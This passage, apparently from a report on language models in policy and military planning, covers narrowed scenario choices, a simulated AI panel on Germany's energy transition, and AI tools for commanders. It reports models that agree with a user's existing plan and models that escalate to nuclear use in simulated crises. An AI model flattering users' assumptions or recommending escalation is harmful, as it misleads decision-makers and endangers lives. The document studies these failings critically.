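The researchers therefore also tested the models on salaries, which can be checked against official records. The models overestimated the pay for AI jobs by 11 per cent and for closely matched non-AI jobs by 3.5 per cent. In a further test, the researchers changed only the job title and kept the occupation, place, industry and year the same. An AI title raised the models' estimates by about 10 per cent, but the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7 per cent more, so the models exaggerated a real difference.

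None of the questions concerned public policy, but a regional government might ask a very similar one, such as what its five most promising industries are. A brief with room for only one or two of the five would include the AI option in most cases.

### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) studied a task closer to a policy decision. They told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to act as public policy experts and divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany, which gave 48 budgets. The researchers compared these with the approximate pattern of actual European social spending.

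The models gave pensions and older people an average of 15 per cent in Spain and 14 per cent in Germany, while the actual share is 40 to 45 per cent. They gave housing more than four times its actual share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent, more than they reflect government accounts.

However, part of the gap arises because the twelve areas include education, justice and the environment, which the actual figures leave out. Any money the models put there reduced the share left for pensions. The last two columns of the table correct for this by counting only the five areas that appear in both sets of figures. The models' figures for pensions and housing are for Spain.

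| Area | Models' average | Actual, approximate | Models, share of the five | Actual, share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

The shortfalls in health and family disappear. The models still give pensions about half of their actual share, and they give housing and employment far more than their actual shares.

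The remaining gap may also arise because the models drift towards an even split among the areas listed. An even split among twelve areas would give each one 8.3 per cent, close to the models' average for housing and GPT-4o's 7.9 per cent for pensions. People also drift towards an even split when they divide probability among the branches of a fault tree. The models didn't do this everywhere, since Claude gave justice only about 1 per cent in Spain. But a ministry might well get a different budget if it listed housing as one of five areas instead of one of twelve.

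The instructions also mentioned a housing crisis in Spain and housing shortages in German cities, and called for a proposal, not a copy of the existing budget. A government might have good reasons to spend more on housing, but it could hardly cut pensions by half, because most of that money is already promised to people who have paid contributions.

The models adapted their budgets little to the country. GPT-4o and DeepSeek divided the money in nearly the same way for Spain and Germany, although the instructions described different problems. Claude moved money from pensions to health in the German budget. DeepSeek's budgets were most like Claude's, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain, although the researchers had expected the Chinese model to differ from the others.

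### How alike the answers are

If different models leave out the same things, asking a second one won't reveal the omission. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 for similarity, and identical ones score 1.

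In 79 per cent of model and request pairings, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese developer wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little variety.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a vocabulary. They instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a similarity score of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them score above 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times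 as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first looked. By this standard, two models with a similarity of 0.71 could be expressing quite different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted how often models repeated the same idea. Of 750 metaphors for time from fifteen newer models, 80 per cent compared it to a river. People have made this comparison since antiquity, so without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models' metaphors are less varied than people's or just as conventional.

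*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) makes that comparison for fiction, using prompts and stories that people posted on an internet forum for writers and models' stories for the same prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, especially when they came from a single model. This is better evidence of narrowness than the similarity scores alone. However, the study covers only short fiction, and a scenario for a ministry has to respect facts that would make human versions more alike too.

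### A chatbot and five climate storylines

*AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024), a brief written for a United Nations forum, is about how to construct a diverse set of scenarios. Carlsen had ChatGPT 3.5 compare the texts of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathway (SSP) storylines, which governments use, and checked its answer against distances from an established quantitative method. ChatGPT did not write any scenarios in this test.

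The chatbot correctly paired SSP2 with SSP4, the closest pair at a distance of 2.2. It also paired SSP1 with SSP5. It called SSP3 the odd one out, and SSP3 is almost the most distant from the rest by the quantitative method. Carlsen judges the result relatively good, especially for less than fifteen minutes' work.

The last pairing, of SSP1 with SSP5, is a worse mistake than that verdict suggests. The chatbot described both storylines as focused on sustainable development, but in SSP5 the world grows rich on fossil fuels. By the quantitative method, SSP5 is slightly further from the others than SSP3 is, and the three most different storylines are SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5. A planner who took one storyline from each of the chatbot's groups could not select all three, because SSP1 and SSP5 are in the same group.

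ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably not confuse the two. Carlsen raises a more lasting objection, that it is almost impossible to trace how a chatbot reached its answer or to reproduce the answer.

### Where the narrowness comes from

Researchers have measured these patterns better than they have explained them. The most obvious cause is the training text. Suppose heavy rain causes half of the river-mouth floods described in that text, storm surges cause 30 per cent and failed dams cause 20 per cent. If the model always gives the most probable answer, it will write about rain every time. Trabelsi and colleagues used settings that made their model choose this way, word by word. If the model picks causes at random in proportion to the text, there is still about an 11 per cent chance that none of ten separate answers will involve a failed dam. A model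 trained on more text about one country's floods would likewise tend to describe those.

A second stage of training can narrow the answers further. Developers usually have people compare answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If raters prefer answers that sound familiar, the most common answer becomes more likely. Suppose rain rises to 90 per cent of answers and dams fall to 2 per cent. There is then an 82 per cent chance that ten requests will produce no answer about dams, even though the model has lost no information about them.

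Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that automatic scores matched people's ratings less well for answers on which the raters disagreed. They had 25 people rate each of a large number of answers, and compared the ratings with scores from automatic judges, including the kind that developers use in training. Training on such scores could favour answers that most people find acceptable over those that some people would find excellent. This could plausibly narrow the scenarios that models write, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

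The same training can also reward a model for agreeing with the user. A council that mentions its plan for a wall may get more futures in which walls work. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, found that some innovation managers used ChatGPT to confirm what they already believed, while others left the whole task to it or used it to support their own thinking. How they used it affected the depth and variety of the results. The OECD's prompts are better in this respect because they explicitly ask for changes that would disrupt the user's plans.

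Order may matter when a model ranks its own list. The model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on what it has already written, so the first option can affect which options follow and the reasons given for them. In Trabelsi and colleagues' study, the models wrote and ranked their lists in a single step, so the results don't show whether a model would still rate an option highest if that option weren't first on the list. A user can check this by shuffling the options and asking for the ranking again in a new conversation.

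Models also show some human biases in judgement. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, including framing, availability and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned). Average rates of biased answers ranged from 18 to 57 per cent. The study used multiple-choice decisions rather than requests for scenarios, but a model that overrates whatever the prompt makes vivid could easily write too many scenarios about it.

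### The case that models widen the range

Supporters of these tools argue the opposite, that models help people consider more futures than they would alone. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that AI, particularly when combined with simulations, can help policymakers explore many possible futures, as long as they still make the judgements themselves. The paper cites an experiment in which help from a language model made human forecasters 23 per cent more accurate without making their forecasts less varied. But the forecasters were answering questions that someone else had chosen, and the hardest task for a scenario team is to think of the questions.

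The Australian trial offers more direct support because it doubled the number of scenarios. According to the university's summary, this increased their diversity, but the summary includes no measure of it. Eight scenarios could easily cover a narrower range of futures than four if several were variations on the same one.

Scenarios from human teams also tend to be alike, so they are a low standard for comparison. Carlsen notes that most scenarios about sustainable development fit one of six familiar types, such as business as usual or regional competition. In Borås, the two groups of managers had 288 combinations to choose from, and their choices agreed on four of the seven themes. Both groups assumed that reuse increases, companies can track most products digitally, recycling goes as far as possible and products become more complex. The managers made these choices before ChatGPT wrote the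 scenarios, so this similarity came from them.

Research on creative work suggests that both sides may be right. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT's product ideas were more likely to find buyers than those of business students, and others in which writers found an AI assistant helpful but their work as a group became less varied. Something similar could happen with flood plans. One town might learn from a model about a storm surge that its river engineers had overlooked. But if every town on the coast asked the same model, they might all prepare for the surge and overlook the failed dam.

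No experiment described here has given human teams and models the same policy question and compared the scenarios they wrote. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that models widen the range of scenarios is most convincing for a small office that would otherwise have none.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

Changing the prompt is the best-supported way to get more varied answers, but the benefit is smaller than it first appears. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five new wordings of a request for a metaphor on twelve topics and fifteen models. The most effective told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. With that wording, a measure of how many independent ways the answers varied almost tripled. Among the answers that a labelling program could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of different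 ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and about twice as many answers could not be classified. Assigning a viewpoint seems to change the style of answers more reliably than it adds ideas. A council that asks a model to answer as a farmer and then as an insurer should check that the two scenarios differ in substance as well as style.

Asking for many answers at once looks more promising. In the same research, 132 of the 750 answers about time offered a list of metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in those lists. The models could evidently produce less common ideas but seldom did when they gave only one. However, the research didn't test asking for a list. The models wrote these lists without being asked to, and most came from five of the fifteen models. The extra variety is also lost if an official asks for thirty flood scenarios and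 keeps only the first three.

Using several models helps to reveal disagreement. Claude gave Spanish pensions 26 per cent and GPT-4o gave them 8 per cent, so a ministry that consulted only one of them would not know how widely the estimates differed. Averaging the two would still have produced too low a figure, because all four models were far below the actual share.

Jiang and colleagues tested a method of picking words that was designed to increase variety, but 61 per cent of response pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the method had never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other settings. Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts reduced most of the biases they tested, including availability bias by up to 15 per cent, but made models more likely to blame people's character for what their circumstances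 had caused.

Another approach is to choose scenarios without a language model. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a planning program that starts from written rules about who can do what to whom and returns one scenario for every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can produce. It doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones. Given six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and a limit of five events per scenario, it produced eight scenarios, with wars between five of the fifteen pairs of countries. These included all three wars that broke out among the six countries by the start of 2026.

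That success is less impressive because the designers knew about the three wars when they published the rules. The rules and the limit of five events also excluded all but eight of the 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace among fifteen pairs of countries. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Because the rules are written down, though, a critic can look for the one that excluded the stoppages, change it and run the program again.

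## An AI panel that picked one energy pathway for Germany

In most of the projects described so far, people helped write and choose the scenarios. Ross and Ross (2026) left nearly all of this work to one language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model simulated a series of workshops on Germany's energy transition, playing five experts who set up the scenarios, ten stakeholders who chose one, and three modelling specialists who turned the choice into numbers. An ordinary program did the calculations between these steps, and nobody intervened. Ross and Ross present the result as a proof of concept, not as advice to the German government.

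### The cross-impact method

The five simulated experts agreed on 15 factors, such as the strictness of climate policy, the role of hydrogen, the growth of the grid and public acceptance. Each factor has three possible states, for example low, medium and high, so there are about 14.3 million (3<sup>15</sup>) combinations. The experts then scored, on a scale from −3 to 3, how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of every other factor. This takes 1,890 scores, nine for each of the 210 ordered pairs of factors.

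The method is called cross-impact balance analysis. The Finnish raters judged how well two developments fit together, but cross-impact scores have a direction, so policy can affect renewables more than renewables affect policy. As Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, defines it, a scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state that the other factors, taken together, support at least as strongly as any alternative. As a formula:

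Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, z<sub>j</sub>) ≥ Σ<sub>i</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l), for every factor j and every state l

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the state of factor i in the scenario, and C<sub>ij</sub>(k, l) is the score for the effect of factor i in state k on state l of factor j. The left side is the total support for factor j's state in the scenario, and the right side is the support for another state.

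Suppose there are only two factors, policy (strict or weak) and renewables (high or low), with these invented scores:

| Cause | Effect on the other factor |
|---|---|
| Strict policy | High renewables +2, low renewables −2 |
| Weak policy | High renewables −1, low renewables +1 |
| High renewables | Strict policy +1, weak policy −1 |
| Low renewables | Strict policy −1, weak policy +1 |

Two of the four combinations are consistent: strict policy with high renewables, and weak policy with low renewables. In the other two, policy pushes renewables towards the opposite state. If an expert thinks a government would respond to low renewables by tightening its policy, and so reverses the signs in the last row, weak policy with low renewables is no longer consistent. Only strict policy with high renewables remains.

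The German panel judged that there was stronger evidence for governments tightening policy after poor results than for governments relaxing it after good ones, and scored the two effects accordingly.

With more factors, the program adds up the scores, so one score of 3 cancels three scores of −1. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, acknowledge that the scores only rank strength, so adding them isn't strictly valid. If an expert used 3 to mean "decisive", replacing it with a larger number could change which scenarios are consistent.

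When Ross and colleagues applied the test to the German scores, only five of the 14.3 million combinations were consistent. Two are dominated by fossil fuels, two are intermediate and one is in line with net-zero emissions. The two fossil-fuel combinations differ in only one factor, as do the two intermediate ones.

### From 10,000 runs to four candidates

The list of five end states didn't include how Germany would reach any of them, so the program simulated pathways from 2025 to 2050. In each period, it moved factors towards their best-supported states. It varied the scores at random to imitate errors in the experts' judgement and unexpected events. Some factors, including policy and public acceptance, also changed by chance between periods, with probabilities that the panel had set. The program ran this simulation 10,000 times.

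An appendix gives only an outline of how four candidates were chosen from these runs. The first cut was based on how often pathways occurred and how much their outcomes differed. The second removed pathways with suspicious patterns, such as backsliding, a late rush to the goal, or a large jump without a credible explanation. The remaining pool had to include at least two pathways that reach the best outcome by 2050. The simulated stakeholders then picked four from this pool and recorded why they rejected the others.

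The rule sets the number of finalists, requires at least two successful pathways and specifies the kinds of pattern to avoid. Analysts still have to decide how large the pool should be, how to measure differences, how to balance frequency and variety, and how late a rush has to be to count, so two analysts who followed the rule could easily end up with different candidates.

The winning pathway shows how much room for interpretation this leaves. Its policy and carbon price tighten only in 2045, together with the final push towards net zero, so a strict reader could have excluded it for a late rush. Public acceptance also falls back in the last period, so the same reader could have excluded it for backsliding.

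### Ten stakeholders with one set of scores

The ten simulated stakeholders represented interests such as industry, unions, investors, households and environmental groups. They agreed on a short list of criteria, including feasibility, ambition and equity, and each stakeholder divided a total weight of 1 among the criteria. The panel as a whole then gave each pathway one score from 1 to 5 on each criterion. To rank the pathways, the program calculated a weighted total for each pathway using each stakeholder's weights, then averaged the ten totals.

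Because all ten stakeholders share the same scores, this gives the same ranking as using their average weights. They can disagree about how much equity matters, but the ranking does not reflect any disagreement about which pathway is more equitable. In a real workshop, a union and an investor might well argue about that most.

Who is on the panel can also determine which pathway wins. Suppose pathway A scores 5 for feasibility and 3 for equity, pathway B scores the reverse, and there are no other criteria. A wins if the average weight on feasibility is above 0.5. If that average is 0.51, replacing a stakeholder who gives feasibility a weight of 0.7 with one who gives it 0.4 lowers the average to 0.48, and B wins.

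The instructions had already narrowed the choice. The panel had to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050 and could choose a high-emissions pathway only if it could justify an exception. At least one criterion also had to measure how well a pathway meets a target such as net zero. This is reasonable for a workshop on how to reach net zero, but the panel's choice is not evidence that Germany is likely to reach it or that it is the best goal.

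After the ranking, the panel held a final discussion in which it could depart from that ranking. According to Ross and Ross, the industry representative at first favoured rapid grid expansion, the civil society representative stressed public acceptance and limits on land use, and the panel settled on a compromise. The same model wrote both representatives' arguments and the compromise.

### Little hydrogen, and strict policy only in 2045

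The chosen pathway reaches net zero with little hydrogen throughout. Policy stays at medium strictness until 2040 and becomes strict in 2045. A reader would probably remember these two features, but neither follows directly from the experts' scores.

Policy is one of the factors that change by chance between periods, and Ross and Ross confirm that a random draw produced the step in 2045. With another draw, it could have come in 2035. The low use of hydrogen is even more surprising, because only one of the five consistent futures that Ross and colleagues list is in line with net zero, and hydrogen plays a major role in it. Something other than the panel's central scores must have kept hydrogen use low in the chosen run, presumably the random disturbances or the factors that change by chance. A ministry that treated the pathway as advice might build fewer hydrogen pipelines partly because of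 a random draw.

The net-zero ending itself has better support. Andrew Ross, one of the two researchers, ran the same scores under several other settings in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026). Almost no pathways ended in high emissions except when he treated the scores as uncertain, and then 2.8 per cent did. This tests the effect of random errors in the scores, but not the effect of using a panel that saw the energy system differently.

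The last three simulated experts turned the pathway's states into numbers for energy models. They also supplied uncertainty ranges, two to four extreme cases for 2050, and two or three alternative pathways, so a modeller who uses the whole package sees more than the selected pathway. A factor keeps the same number while it stays in the same state, unless the experts override it. The storyline describes a decisive shift in 2035, but the figures for emissions and the carbon price stay flat until 2040 and then jump. Ross and Ross smoothed the curves in their charts and warn that some of the jumps may be implausible.

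### What the transcripts let a reader check

Ross and Ross published the workshop transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, and argue that they make the process auditable. Ordinary expert workshops, they say, cost more, take longer and usually leave less of a record of how the participants reached agreement. They have a point, since anyone who wants to know why the IPCC's writing team chose its four marker scenarios in 1998 has little more than two general criteria to go on.

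The table lists the choices that could have changed the result and what an outsider can do about each.

| Choice | How another choice could have mattered | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 factors | Carbon capture isn't among them, so no pathway could feature it | Read the reasons for the factors included |
| Three states per factor | A finer scale would allow smaller steps in policy | Read the definitions |
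| The 1,890 scores | One score can decide whether a future is consistent | Change a score and recompute |
| Chances and random draws | Policy could have tightened earlier, or not at all | Simulate new pathways |
| The four candidates | No other pathway could win | Read why the panel rejected others in the pool |
| The criteria | Without one for climate targets, a slower pathway might have ranked first | Drop one and recompute the ranking |
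| The pathways' scores | One point could reverse a close ranking | Change a score and recompute |
| The stakeholders and their weights | Other members would have had other priorities | Change the weights and recompute |
| The final discussion | The panel could overrule the ranking | Compare the choice with the ranking |

The calculations are the easiest part to check. The scores are public, and Ross's free software package, *PyCIB*, finds consistent scenarios and simulates pathways with random disturbances. But Ross and Ross haven't published the code that ran the workshops, so an outsider can't easily rerun the panel.

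Reading the transcripts takes about 17 hours at 250 words a minute. A reader who did so could find arguments that contradict one another, scores without a stated reason, and candidates that the panel dismissed too quickly. A factor that no simulated expert proposed is much harder to notice. Ross and Ross suggest that a differently worded prompt could steer the panel towards capturing carbon dioxide from the air or towards using less energy. If the model tends to favour familiar options, as other models do, all its simulated experts may overlook the same unfamiliar ones.

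The panel's stated reasons may also not be the real ones. One model wrote the whole debate, and a persuasive argument in it may not have determined the choice. Human experts can rationalise too, but ten human stakeholders have ten sources of information, and a researcher can question each of them separately afterwards.

### Whether a second panel would have agreed

A transcript records one run, so it can't show what the same model would have chosen on another day, or what a different model would have. Studies of other tasks suggest that whether the choice would change depends on the question. *AutoMARS* (Quan, 2026) had a model judge which of two American counties faced the greater supply-chain risk. It tested three pairs, 20 times in each order, and the model named the same county in a pair nearly every time. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026),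 Gemini 3 Flash's overall accuracy varied by only 0.2 percentage points over five runs of an exam.

Models answer open questions less consistently than factual ones. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about a paper eight times. The answers had an average similarity of 0.92 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, but 0.66 over all the questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested something closer to a policy choice by giving models each prompt about escalation five times. All five answers were identical for 43 per cent of prompts, and for 72 per cent with Gemini. For 11 per cent, the answers included both no escalation and nuclear escalation.

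Early choices can also change the result of a long task. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), models that repeated the same data analysis produced separate clusters of estimates, apparently because they had prepared the data differently. The German panel made far more choices in sequence. If ten of them mattered and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being repeated, all ten would be repeated in about 60 per cent of reruns. Some of the differences might not change which pathway won, but checking would require running the panel again.

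Human panels aren't very repeatable either. Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj report in *Silicon Reviewers* that different reviewers would reverse a quarter of research funding decisions. A second human panel is expensive, but Ross and Ross put the marginal cost of a simulated one at close to zero. They suggest rerunning the simulated panel to see how its choice changes when, for example, campaigners replace industry representatives.

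Because panels are easy to rerun, an adviser who wants a particular answer could also convene fifty, keep the one that chose the preferred pathway, and publish its full transcript. The transcript would be authentic, but readers would have no way of knowing about the other forty-nine panels. Nothing suggests that Ross and Ross did this, but a transcript can't rule it out.

### The researchers' own caveats

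Ross and Ross warn that a pathway can pass the consistency test and still make an unconvincing story, and that any such weakness carries into later steps. They describe the results as conditional on broad prompts and the AI panels' choices, and recommend that human experts check or correct the work at each stage. In his later paper, Ross more bluntly describes simulations of this type as structured judgement for exploration and stress-testing, and says that treating the pathways as "policy-grade outputs" expects too much of the method.

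Such warnings can get lost when others reuse the data. In their sensitivity analysis, Ross and colleagues call the scores "agreed by the experts", which a reader could easily take to mean human experts.

Ross and Ross also describe a simpler way to choose, without stakeholders. A program could take the most common state of each factor in each period, find the simulated pathway closest to that combination, and add a few outliers for stress tests. Anyone with the runs could repeat this selection once the analysts had defined "closest" and "outlier". Ross and Ross preferred the panel because such a rule leaves no record of which values the choice favoured. But the two methods can be used together, and printing the most typical pathway next to the panel's choice would have shown readers whether low hydrogen and late policy were common among the 10,000 runs or peculiar to the pathway the panel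 picked.

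## Courses of action generated by AI for military commanders

In military planning, a course of action is a proposed way to carry out a mission that specifies which units do what, when, and with what support. A commander's staff usually drafts several, drops those that couldn't work, tests the rest against the enemy's likely responses, and briefs the commander on two or three. Richards and Arrington explain in *The Machine Staff* (2026) that staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision, from the latest intelligence to the state of supplies.

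Leaving a course of action out of a commander's briefing is agenda-setting, because it removes an option the commander could have chosen. Commanders can't choose which scenario occurs, but scenarios still matter because staffs commonly test plans against only two versions of the enemy's behaviour, the most likely and the most dangerous. A plan that would fail against a third version can therefore look safe.

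### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test whether software could speed up parts of this work. In each of the last two experiments, six companies and one military team built tools and tested them with serving operators over two weeks.

DASH 2, held in the summer, was about matching a weapon system to a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did, and was about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, gave different figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took about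 eight seconds and produced ten options, while people took 16 minutes and produced three. By his figures, the software produced only about three times as many options, and neither article explains how the options were counted. He added that not all the software's options were viable, and gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to review those for one problem. In practice, the officer would look at the first few, so the ranking would matter more than the number of solutions.

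DASH 3, in September, moved on to full courses of action. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. According to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable.

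This comparison favours the software because the 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, whereas the 48 per cent is typical of the human teams. Henley gives no score for the other tools, and the best human team may have done much better than 48 per cent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up the data and translated the written briefing for its software beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

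The experiment measured whether each option could work, but not whether the options differed or included the best one. A tool that proposed ten slight variations on one safe plan could score 100 per cent. A human team that proposed three quite different plans, one of which ran short of fuel, would score 67 per cent but might give its commander a better choice.

In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes how the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in May 2026. The first recommends what can be done about a target, the second ranks the means of doing it, and the third adds the support each one needs, in order of rank. If the first tool doesn't list jamming a radar as an alternative to bombing it, the second can't rank jammers. The tools also share one interface whichever company made them, so an officer might not notice if a change of supplier changed the ranking.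 Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who packages options for a general. He told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that early trends again showed faster decisions, but that the analysis wasn't finished.

### From drafting plans to ranking strikes

Thunderforge, a Pentagon project run with Scale AI, is meant for larger plans. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it would help draft plans and run AI war games of alternative courses of action. By October 2026 the US commands for the Pacific and Europe were using it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an item promoting a Scale AI e-book. According to the summary, an unnamed research organisation found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. This evidence is weak, and it doesn't show how the software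 affects the choice of plan, because mission analysis comes before anyone drafts options. If the same models write the plans and run the war games, an enemy response that the models overlook will be missing from both.

Other projects focus more on speed. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and turns it into "clearly presented options", according to a press release quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). In October, Special Operations Command agreed to test a planning system called Omega. Its maker says commanders can use it to repair a plan in seconds when the fighting changes (*Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*).

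The best-documented use in war is that of Palantir's Maven Smart System. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven proposes and ranks the forces that could carry out a strike, and an officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven also generated courses of action, including attack routes and munitions.

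Time, distance and fuel are sensible criteria for choosing an aircraft, but they can't show that the target is wrong. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary US assessment found intelligence maps did not show that the building had been converted from military use to a school. Officials thought human error was the likely cause, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. But any list of options based on those maps would have had the same gap, however well the software ranked them.

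### How generated scenarios could make a nuclear crisis worse

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, is concerned with systems that describe what an enemy may do next. He argued in 2026 that leaders who use language models to imagine how a nuclear crisis might unfold could make the crisis worse in three ways.

The first is that extreme escalation becomes thinkable. Johnson assumes that models will describe it too often, because scholars have written far more about wars and escalation than about crises that subsided. He also assumes that leaders under pressure will mistake a vivid scenario for a prediction, and that repetition will bring it into plans and doctrine. The experiments in which imagining an outcome made people expect it more give the second assumption some support. The third is harder to judge, because armed forces planned for nuclear war long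 before language models existed. A system that never mentioned escalation would be dangerous too, so the danger depends on how often such scenarios appear and what appears next to them.

The second danger is that a system misreads an adversary's intentions. Troop movements can mean an attack, an exercise or a warning, and Johnson fears that software will reduce this ambiguity to a label and a percentage. He cites Iran's 2025 retaliation against a US base in Qatar, which Iran calibrated to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but Johnson thinks a model might have classified the attack simply as aggression. His claim about the model is conjecture, although a researcher could test it by giving a model the reports available at the time.

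The third danger combines the other two. One side's system predicts an attack, so that side raises its alert level. The other side's system classifies the alert as preparation for an attack and recommends precautions, which the first system then treats as confirmation of its prediction. This can happen only if both governments act on their systems' warnings, each can see the other's precautions, and no hotline call or sceptical adviser interrupts the exchange.

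Johnson illustrates a feedback loop with an invented crisis over Taiwan in 2028. In it, a US system estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. American forces disperse their aircraft, China mobilises its missile brigades in response, and the system raises its estimate to 95 per cent.

A system could produce this jump simply by ignoring how its own side's actions affect China's. Suppose that China would normally be four times as likely to mobilise if it were planning a strike as if it weren't. Seeing a mobilisation should then multiply the odds of a strike by four, which raises the probability from 82 to 95 per cent. But once the Americans have raised their own alert, China has a reason to mobilise whether or not it was planning a strike, so the mobilisation is little evidence of a plan and the estimate should barely move.

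The argument rests largely on this story and a similar one about India and Pakistan. Both are fictional, and Johnson wrote them with the help of language models, partly to show how such models portray a crisis. The stories show how a loop could form but not how likely one is. A detailed chain of events can also seem more probable than it is, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the forecasters. A loop that needed four independent steps, each with an even chance, would complete about 6 per cent of the time. That would still be alarming for nuclear war, but nobody knows the real chances.

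In both stories, someone in the room offers an innocent explanation and is overruled. The screen shows a single future with a number attached, while the alternative comes only from a worried officer. A system that had to show the best case that the events are an exercise next to the case that they are an attack would help that officer more.

### The case for restraint

Holmes and Wheeler, whose work Johnson discusses, expect AI to give leaders more room for restraint. They argue that its unemotional analysis can help leaders understand how a crisis looks to the other side. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* reports their view that AI can help decipher an adversary's possible motives, but feels neither fear nor trust and should complement human judgement, not replace it.

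Their argument also requires that fear is narrowing the leader's view, that the model supplies a reading the leader missed, and that the leader takes it seriously. Johnson accepts that AI could support restraint under the right conditions, so the disagreement is mainly about what these systems will do in an actual crisis.

Others see similar benefits. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early-warning systems could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, a use close to the one that worries Johnson. He opposes reducing human involvement in decisions to launch.

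### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model gave in to its opponent, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

These results support Johnson's premise that models readily produce escalation. They also count against assuming that an unemotional adviser will be cautious. But the models produced detailed reasoning about what their opponents believed and intended, which is the ability Holmes and Wheeler hope to use. A model may therefore explain an adversary's motives well and still recommend a dangerous response.

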